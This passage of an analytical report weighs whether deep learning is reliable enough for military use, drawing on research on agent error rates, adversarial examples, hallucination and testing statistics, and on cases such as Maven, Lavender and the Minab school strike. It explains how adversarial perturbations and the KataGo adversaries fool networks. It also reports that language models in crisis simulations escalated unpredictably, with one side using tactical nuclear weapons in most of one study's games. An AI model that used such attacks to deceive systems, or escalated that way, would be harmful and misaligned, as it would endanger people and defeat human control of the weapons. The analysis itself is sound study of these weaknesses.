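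Under this model, all horizons grow at the same rate, so high reliability at a given task length comes later than 50% reliability, but it does come. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about two years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 13 months. That would help a plan with a 2031 deadline. But in OpenAI's records of real research tasks, the 80% horizon appeared to barely change while the 50% horizon doubled, which does not fit the model.

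Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, and found that the risk of failure seemed to fall as tasks went on. A falling risk makes long tasks easier, and short tasks harder, than the half-life model implies. With the Weibull curve Hamilton found typical of AI agents, a model with a 12-hour half-life would have a 99% horizon of under 40 seconds instead of ten minutes. METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull but gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR had said in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it had too little data to measure even the 95% horizon with confidence.

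The finding that risk falls during a task may itself be an illusion created by pooling easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half a half-life of ten hours, with constant risk within each task. When the tasks are pooled, 53% of attempts fail in the first hour but only 8% of the survivors fail in the second, because almost all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves can never rule out that the risk rises during a task.

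Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a constant or falling risk. They are consistent with mistakes that build on one another, or with tasks whose difficulty grows faster than the time people need to complete them. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The paper is a preprint, its assumptions cannot be tested with the data, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics.

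Experiments that count individual steps avoid some of these difficulties. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), constant decay per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Among models that answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Seeing mistakes in its earlier answers also made a model more likely to make new ones.

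Reasoning models have considerably reduced compounding error since 2024, at least where the plan is known and each step is simple. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, could not manage four steps at once, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

A further remedy is to check every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. For each move, their system asked for answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and has a single rival, it wins with probability

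p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99% and a lead of two votes, a step fails about once in 10,000 tries, and the twenty-step job above succeeds 99.8% of the time instead of 82%. The models did not need to be very advanced.

Voting only helps if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a classifier recognises a certain decoy correctly in 40% of attempts, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its success to about 16%. Repeated attempts also tend to fail together. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Someone must also divide the job into small steps beforehand, which is feasible for loading a transport aircraft but much less feasible for fighting a battle.

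### Conditions that nobody sampled

Testing a network on random cases gives a statistical guarantee about its error rate. Suppose engineers stop changing a network and then test it on n cases drawn independently from the distribution P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate on P exceeds the measured rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 test images, the chance that the true rate is more than two percentage points above the measured one is below 0.04%.

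That guarantee applies only to P. Under a different distribution Q, the error rate can rise by as much as the distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of cases under P and under Q. If P and Q have no cases in common, this distance is 1, and the error rate on Q could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Some shifts don't invalidate the guarantee because engineers can measure and correct for them. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 5% of the test images were taken at night, its average error is about 2.5%. An army that fights half its battles at night should expect 15.5%. It can calculate that figure in advance, but it can't calculate the error for a type of camouflage that appears in no test image.

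In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed that an experimental US Air Force targeting program had this problem. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when it looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Engineers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time on this data but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Simpson said "It was confidently wrong," as quoted in HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

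Simpson's account illustrates the danger well but provides little measurement of it. The reports omit the number of test images and the type of network, and they differ on whether the missiles were surface-to-surface or surface-to-air. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change caused the failure. HotHardware blamed poor training and suggested using computer-generated images of missiles from many angles. That would probably have fixed this failure, since viewing angle is easy to simulate, but it would not have helped with a change the engineers hadn't anticipated.

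The program's overconfidence was arguably a worse fault than its low accuracy. If a detector reports only 25% confidence from overhead, an operator can send another sensor or ignore the detector, but a report of 90% confidence gives the operator no warning of a likely error.

Larger models and data sets have helped with unfamiliar images, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models on pictures with noise, masked areas, digital corruption and changes of artistic style. On average, a tenfold increase in model size cut the rate at which these changes fooled the models by 13.4%, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by 3.2%. At that pace, going from the smallest training set (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) would cut the rate by only 13 or 14%. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than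 others trained on far larger sets, which is encouraging for armed forces that can choose their data but can't collect billions of examples.

The language-model agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped when a tool failed or a database changed its format. Many did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently, although the latest models were modestly better. Neither these results nor the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how well a small network on a drone would interpret an unfamiliar infrared image.

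The Air Force's other answer is to restrict where it uses AI. Luke Cropsey, who led its programme for a digital "battle network", argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when uses are narrow, operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can question them. This is sensible, but operators need time and an independent source of information to do so.

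### Inputs that an enemy has altered

The best-known example of deliberate deception is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to see. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, recognised the panda in the original but classified the altered version as a gibbon with high confidence (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

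Their explanation starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the total can change by as much as

ε × m × n

A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. With ε = 0.007, the value used for the panda, and an average weight of 0.01, an attacker can move the total by more than 10, which is easily enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about ε × m × √n, or 0.03, nearly 400 times less. So a network that is almost unaffected by a dirty lens can still be fooled by an attacker who chooses every change to push the total in the same direction.

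Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were vulnerable because they behave much like this simple classifier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts them, reporting that networks behave in an unusually non-linear way along the directions that attacks exploit. The cause of the vulnerability is therefore less settled than the formula suggests, though the vulnerability itself is not in dispute.

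No theorem shows that deep networks must be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists such changes, but it is difficult to find one by training. They added altered images to the training data, a method called adversarial training, and the error rate on altered pictures of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the improved network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81%.

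Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far this method could go. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, and used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as horses and ships. The best networks classify nearly all the original pictures correctly. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 3% of its range, the record accuracy was 71% until Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74%.

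They also fitted a scaling law, which predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large the network and the data become. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, for a task that a young child could do. On this evidence, achieving robustness through scale alone would take far too much compute to be practical.

A network that reached the 90% ceiling would be about as accurate as a person. People also scored around 90% on the altered pictures, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like the object named in the label. The projection is a curve fitted for one training method, so it might not apply to a better one.

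Go provides a cleaner test because the best programs are far better than any human, and the rules limit what an attacker can do. Earlier researchers had nevertheless trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest openly available program, in 97% of games by luring it into misjudging a large ring of stones. Amateurs easily learn to see the danger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

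- KataGo's developer added examples of the losing positions to its training. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 92% of games again. This took 8% as much compute as the defence.
- Tseng and colleagues put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new one still won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defender's compute.
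- They replaced the program's type of network with a vision transformer. It fell for the same kind of trick.

This is strong evidence that superhuman average skill does not make a program robust. The defences did make attacks harder, though, and some attacks were much less effective when the program spent longer on each move. The attackers could also query a copy of the program as often as they liked, which an enemy normally couldn't do with a military system unless it captured or stole one. Secrecy is only partial protection, because an input designed to fool one network often fools others, as Goodfellow and colleagues found.

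Battlefield deception differs from both experiments. An enemy usually can't edit the pixels inside a sensor, so it has to change the vehicle itself in a way that works from several angles and distances, which is harder than altering the panda image. But the change doesn't have to be invisible, and armies have been painting and disguising equipment for over a century. Combining several kinds of sensor makes deception harder because the enemy has to fool all of them at once.

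Whether a language model withstands attack depends on how both attacker and defender use their resources. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes evidence that letting a model compute for longer before it answers can reliably improve its resistance. But many attacks also improve with more compute, and scale makes some weaknesses worse. Experiments that hold the attacker's resources fixed therefore can't show who would win if both sides kept adding more. A state at war would have large resources for attacks and could keep adapting them after the defender had fielded its system.

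### Confident falsehoods

Language models also make confident errors when no one is attacking them. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. Their mathematical analysis shows that the usual training objectives would produce some errors even if the training text contained none. This result does not depend on the model being a transformer or predicting the next word, so a new architecture would not automatically prevent these errors.

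A language model that has never read a certain person's birthday cannot infer it from patterns in other people's birthdays. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, its probabilities are reasonable, but any date it names has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a lower limit on the rate of such errors. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated and predicts text well, and that its training documents are drawn independently from one distribution.

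These theorems concern models that answer by imitating the distribution of text, not every system that could be built around a network. A program that looked up answers in a verified list and otherwise replied that it didn't know would never state a falsehood, although it would be useless for most questions. Cummings is therefore right that developers cannot eradicate hallucinations in models that must always answer, but the claim is too strong for systems that may decline to answer.

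Ordinary scoring discourages models from declining to answer. If a test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know", guessing always raises the expected score, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Developers could use such penalties in training as well as in tests.

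The idea of a machine that declines to answer is decades old. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Suppose an intelligence staff considers a false report ten times as bad as having to check a report by hand. The software should then answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct, and pass the other cases to an analyst.

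This works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it labels 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrongly, and an analyst checks the 200 it is least sure about. If these include 40 of the errors, the error rate among the other 800 falls from 5% to 1.25%. If the software's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 200 will include about ten errors, and the rate among the other 800 stays at 5%.

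A well-calibrated model's confidence scores don't necessarily help an analyst choose which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They also found that models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones had generally improved on simulated customer service tasks but not on the GAIA benchmark, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

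A model's confidence scores can also become unreliable in the same unfamiliar conditions that reduce its accuracy. A rule that accepted detections above 80% confidence would have accepted the Air Force program's false detections. Some military systems also can't usefully withhold a decision when confidence is low. If an interceptor's software can't confidently identify which object is the warhead, doing nothing lets the warhead through.

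### How many tests are enough

An armed force that can't prove a network safe has to test it. If a system fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need around 4,750 in total, with no further failures. Even a system that fails only once in 10,000 uses has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 3,000 trials.

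Rabanser and colleagues list two civilian standards that show how quickly it becomes impractical to prove reliability by testing alone. The strictest industrial safety level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers therefore rely on design analysis, backups and strict control of how software is written. If such methods do not work on deep networks, as the JASON panel feared, more of the evidence for safety has to come from testing.

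The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the system always gives the same result in a given scenario, they learn no more than they would from 30 trials. If they see no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, not 0.1%. The agreement between repeated runs in METR's data suggests this is a practical concern for AI agents.

The test scenarios must also resemble the war. Four kinds of weather, three ranges and five types of camouflage make 60 combinations, and a separate guarantee for each would take 3,000 trials, or 180,000 in all. Simulators can easily run that many, but the results then hold only for simulated conditions. Testers must also start the count again whenever the network changes. If the Pentagon wanted to install a new model within 30 days of release and show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, it would have to run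 100 trials a day without a failure, which is nearly impossible for missiles fired on a range.

Random trials are even less useful for predicting how a system will perform under deliberate attack. The Go program KataGo could win many thousands of games against ordinary opponents and still lose most games to an adversary that had studied it. Testers have to search for weaknesses as an enemy would, and if they find none, they may just have looked in the wrong place.

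### What is proven and what has improved

The premise that the weaknesses follow from the mathematics of deep learning mixes theorems with experimental results.

| Source of error | What is a theorem | What is an observation | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps | Success falls as p^t when steps are independent and nobody corrects errors | Agents do worse on longer tasks; how the risk changes during a task is disputed | Much better on simple steps, through reasoning and voting |
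| Unfamiliar conditions | A guarantee from random tests covers only the conditions sampled | Accuracy can collapse after a change of sensor and angle | Better for general-purpose models; little public evidence for military sensors |
| Deliberate attack | No theorem that all networks must be vulnerable | New attackers beat every defence tested in Go; scaling helps image networks only slowly | Some gains from longer computation; no general solution |
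| Confident falsehoods | Some errors are unavoidable for calibrated text predictors under stated assumptions | Models often answer when they should decline | Better calibration; uneven ability to spot their own errors |
| Too few tests | About 3/n at 95% confidence after n clean, independent trials | Real trials are often repetitive or unrealistic | None in the arithmetic; cheaper simulation |

The theorems are a less serious obstacle than the vulnerability to attack, because engineers can work around each one, for example by checking intermediate steps, restricting the conditions of use or letting the system abstain. These remedies work best for decision-support software, whose users have time to check its output. Nobody has proved that the vulnerability to attack is unavoidable, but more than a decade of work has not fixed it, and it matters most for weapons that choose targets by themselves.

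## How AI has performed in military trials and in combat

The mathematical weaknesses of deep learning matter to military plans only if they cause failures in practice. Military AI can also fail because a database is out of date, two systems don't exchange information, staff trust the software too much, or nobody tested it properly. If a flawless model would also have failed given the same inputs, the learning method did not cause the failure.

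Most available figures come from the armed forces and manufacturers whose systems they describe, and outsiders have checked few of them. Independent checks may become even rarer in the United States, because Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025.

### Recognising targets

The most specific public figures on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, come from the department's own data, which Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Part of that drop may be because the images contained less information, since people also see less in a snowstorm. The rest is the kind of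 failure that sceptics of deep learning predict. No comparable figure for the current version appears to be public.

Maven's defenders point to its speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that in 2022 an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' first experiment, in 2020, had not gone especially well, so the system and its users improved a lot in two years. But the years and circumstances compared are different, and the comparison measures labour, not how many of the targets were correct.

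Software can be faster than human analysts but less accurate. Suppose analysts classify 1,000 vehicles at 84% accuracy while the software classifies 10,000 at 60%. The software gets about seven times as many right, but it also makes 4,000 mistakes instead of 160. The extra correct classifications are worth the added mistakes if someone has time to check the results, but certainly not if each result leads to a strike.

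High test scores on radar images can be misleading. Researchers often test recognition on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s, and networks have identified its ten vehicle types with about 99% accuracy since 2016. *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li et al., 2023) found that the networks were partly recognising the ground around the vehicles, because vehicle type and background were correlated in the data. More varied images would remove that clue, but a human analyst would hardly have used it, so the problem lies in the learning method as well as the data.

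In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to score people by how likely they were to be militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said that a manual check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

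If the 90% figure were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls this a 10% false positive rate, but that term means the share of civilians whom a system marks as militants. Among half a million civilians, a 10% rate would wrongly mark 50,000 people. The 90% figure is uncertain, because it depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers, an error that even a flawless model would have learned. Better software also would not have given the officers more than 20 seconds.

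No error rate has been made public for AI-assisted targeting in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A 1% error rate would mean 130 mistaken targets in that month. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes, but no measurement of how well it did either job has come to light. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). A comparison of losses with and without the tool would be better evidence than his impression.

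### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200, most of them children. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late November, so the public account depends on reporters and anonymous officials. They describe a series of failures:

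1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards. A wall separated it from the compound by 2016, but the American target database still listed the site as military.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noted the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Colleagues reviewed the building several more times without correcting the record, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).
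3. Maven helped to compress the preparation of target lists from hours into minutes. Some staff at US Central Command expected it to notice outdated intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report.
4. Nobody from the teams that assess the risk to civilians reviewed the site. The Trump administration had ended the programme behind those teams in 2025, as described by Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

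The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly aimed at coordinates someone had supplied. He had no inside knowledge, but the officials' account agrees with his.

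Even a flawless model would have listed the school as a target if it relied on the database. The causes were therefore mainly stale data, unconnected systems and misplaced trust. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't excuse selling or buying a system without making sure its users know what it doesn't check.

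More AI might have helped, because the playground and sports markings were visible from above and software could have compared the old record with recent images or a public map. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. These have reportedly found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors they miss.

### Plans written by machines

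The US Air Force has run the most detailed recent trials of AI planning. In its DASH experiments, seven teams of programmers spend two weeks building software for a simulated battle, and the Air Force compares the results with the work of officers who don't have the software.

In DASH 2, in July 2025, software and officers each matched weapons to targets. The software proposed ten options in about eight seconds, while the officers took 16 minutes to propose three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's options were unworkable. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day, and he thought two weeks was too short to build enough checks into the software. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the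 officers took to propose three themselves.

The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as the officers. It also reports that a single adjustment would have raised one program's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If so, that program's errors arose more because it was unfinished than because of any limit of machine learning.

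In the DASH 3 test in September 2025, the best program produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of them were "viable and tactically valid", according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article by the Air Force unit that took part. Officers typically needed about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were valid. The organisers saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

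The 97% is the best program's score, so it probably overstates how well such software would do in general. If seven equally good programs were each right 85% of the time and were judged on 30 plans, the luckiest would score around 93 or 94%. But such luck can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%. The test conditions raise a more serious doubt, because the enemy was simulated, the simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, and people had to add effects such as closed airfields by hand. One participating officer described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions", which is compatible with the official score if valid plans still needed work.

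A larger follow-up took place in May 2026. Its director reported significantly faster decision-making, but the analysis was still unfinished in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

Studies outside the Air Force have had more mixed results. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory had GPT-4 plan battles in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. It wrote plans in seconds and did better overall than older learning systems, but lost more of its own troops. It might have lost fewer if its goal had given more weight to casualties.

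Researchers have had language models play governments in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, and all of them sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but newer ones were no more cautious when Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play 21 nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

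It is hard to say what failed in these simulations. The models may have learned from fiction and strategic theory, in which crises escalate more often than in history, or they may have treated the exercise as a game. There is also no correct answer to compare their decisions with. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, notes that an officer can check whether a vehicle is a tank, but that a failed plan may still have been the best one available. For plans and predictions of enemy intent, he therefore wants commanders to judge whether staff and software together notice changes and correct themselves, not only how accurate the model is.

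### Aircraft that learned to fight

AI trained to fly aircraft has performed well, at least on narrowly defined tasks. In August 2020 a program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program always had exact data on its opponent's position, which no real sensor guarantees, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots from making in training.

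DARPA and the Air Force then put software pilots trained by machine learning into the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software, and by the end the aircraft was dogfighting a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won. In 2025, Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with Helsing's machine-learning software in control, including in mock combat beyond visual range against another Gripen. The software steered the aircraft and signaled to the pilot when to fire.

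These flights are good evidence that skills learned in a simulator can carry over to a real aircraft, which some people doubted. They are weaker evidence of how the software would perform in war, because the opponents were known types of aircraft in reserved airspace, and the organisations that ran the tests wanted the technology to succeed. The two prototypes of the Air Force's drone wingman first flew in August and October 2025. Their early flights tested the aircraft and basic autonomy, so they can't show how well learned software would perform in combat.

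Users can also switch a tool off before anyone sees how well it works. The War Zone reports that in a DARPA test several years ago, a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Ukrainian guidance and swarms

Ukraine has used last-mile guidance, which steers a drone after jamming has cut its radio link, in far more real attacks than any trial could include. The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3.

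The improvement is plausible, but the exact figures are less trustworthy. They do not come from a controlled trial, and manufacturers and military units both have reasons to report success. The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. If guided drones hit 75% of the targets they lock on to, but only half of the drones get close enough to lock on, about 38% of launches result in a hit. Units may also save the guided drones for easy targets, which would raise their hit rate.

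Finding a target is much harder than following one that an operator has already picked. Matviyuk said automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". He expects it to work better in large offensives against equipment in the open. His estimate is a single developer's impression, but it goes against his commercial interest. For drones from his company and the other Ukrainian makers that Military Times interviewed, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

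Ukrainian swarms are still small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that units had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones at a time and at most eight. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Swarmer had tested up to 25 together. These attacks show that small groups of drones can cooperate in combat, but they are far less advanced than hundreds of drones choosing their own targets.

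During a US Navy exercise off California in 2025, Reuters reported, one autonomous drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. In an earlier accident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it. People familiar with the tests blamed human error and poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software, problems that better image recognition would not have fixed.

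### Which failures support the mathematical argument

The table sorts the main failures by their most likely cause. These judgements are tentative because no public investigation has isolated the cause of any of the failures.

| Case | What went wrong | Most likely causes | Would a flawless model have failed too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's image recognition (figures from 2024) | Accuracy below 30% in bad conditions | Learning method; too few suitable images | Partly, if the images held too little information |
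| Radar recognition on MSTAR | Networks relied on the background | Narrow data; learning method | Perhaps, with only those images to learn from |
| Lavender in Gaza | About one name in ten reportedly wrong | Doubtful labels; hasty approval | Probably, given the same labels |
| Minab school strike | School listed as a naval facility | Stale data; unlinked systems; overreliance; staff cuts | Yes, unless it checked newer images |
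| DASH 2 | Unsuitable weapons proposed for the weather | Unfinished software; too little testing | Only if it had no weather data |
| Crisis simulations | Frequent or unpredictable escalation | Unclear, perhaps the learning method | No agreed right answer |
| Automatic targeting in Ukraine | More than half of targets missed | Camouflage; learning method | Partly, if the target was truly invisible |
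| US Navy drone boats | Collision and capsizing | Links between systems; human error | Yes |

The learning method is a likely cause of failure mostly when a network has to recognise something in poor conditions or something an enemy is hiding. These cases matter most for weapons that select their own targets. The deadliest failure in the table, at Minab, provides almost no support for the argument from mathematics.

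The Air Force general who disclosed the failed targeting test of 2021 blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Sceptics can fairly object that the need for more data comes from the learning method itself. A soldier who has seen a few photographs of a tank can usually recognise it under snow, whereas a network may need many snowy examples. Both explanations can be true, but the difference matters for forecasting because an army can collect more snowy images by 2031 without any advance in deep learning.

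Testing can also miss weaknesses that only appear in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but repeatedly adjusted and tested in temperate Europe. Each adjustment may improve its performance in Europe but worsen it in the tropics, and nobody would notice until the weapon was used there.

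### Whether human error is the right yardstick

Defenders of military AI ask whether it does better than the people and methods it replaces. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Officers in DASH 3 produced invalid plans about half the time. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software that flagged such assumptions could save lives.

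Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reject the comparison in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that safety engineers should measure a dangerous system against a level of harm that society has agreed to accept. For instance, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people. No legislature or regulator has set such a limit for military AI, so in practice the companies that sell it decide how much testing is enough. Khlaaf and West also consider average human performance a misleading standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

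The two sides are answering different questions. A commander who must choose today between software and a tired staff needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes, but a government deciding whether to buy a weapon needs a limit on mistakes that doesn't depend on how bad the alternative is. Comparing software's error rate with that of humans can also mislead because it ignores volume. If analysts nominate 50 targets a day and get 4% wrong, they make two mistakes a day, while software that nominates 1,000 and gets 1% wrong makes ten.

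Errors also accumulate when one program passes its results to another, as they do over the steps of a long task, so the whole system needs testing even when each program scores well on its own. A person reviewing the final output may catch some of the errors, but IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that the software has already shaped the choice by then. Drawing on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and others, Pfaff adds that people may pay the least attention to the software that fails least often.

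Lewis thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. By that standard, the Iran campaign has gone badly so far. The Pentagon has not published an error rate, and Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for features that would protect civilians.

### What sets the pace

Some analysts think that institutions hold back military AI more than algorithms do. The best evidence for this comes from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who studied two jobs besides targeting in which AI could help, supplying ammunition to artillery units and planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They found that the main obstacle in both was getting access to data, not developing software. Much of the data is in slides and home-made spreadsheets that belong to individual units. The tools they describe do not yet exist, so the time savings they expect are estimates.

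The target database behind the Minab strike has a similar history. It dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, said in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs. Its automated replacement is years late, according to the Los Angeles Times. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, the old database is still authoritative.

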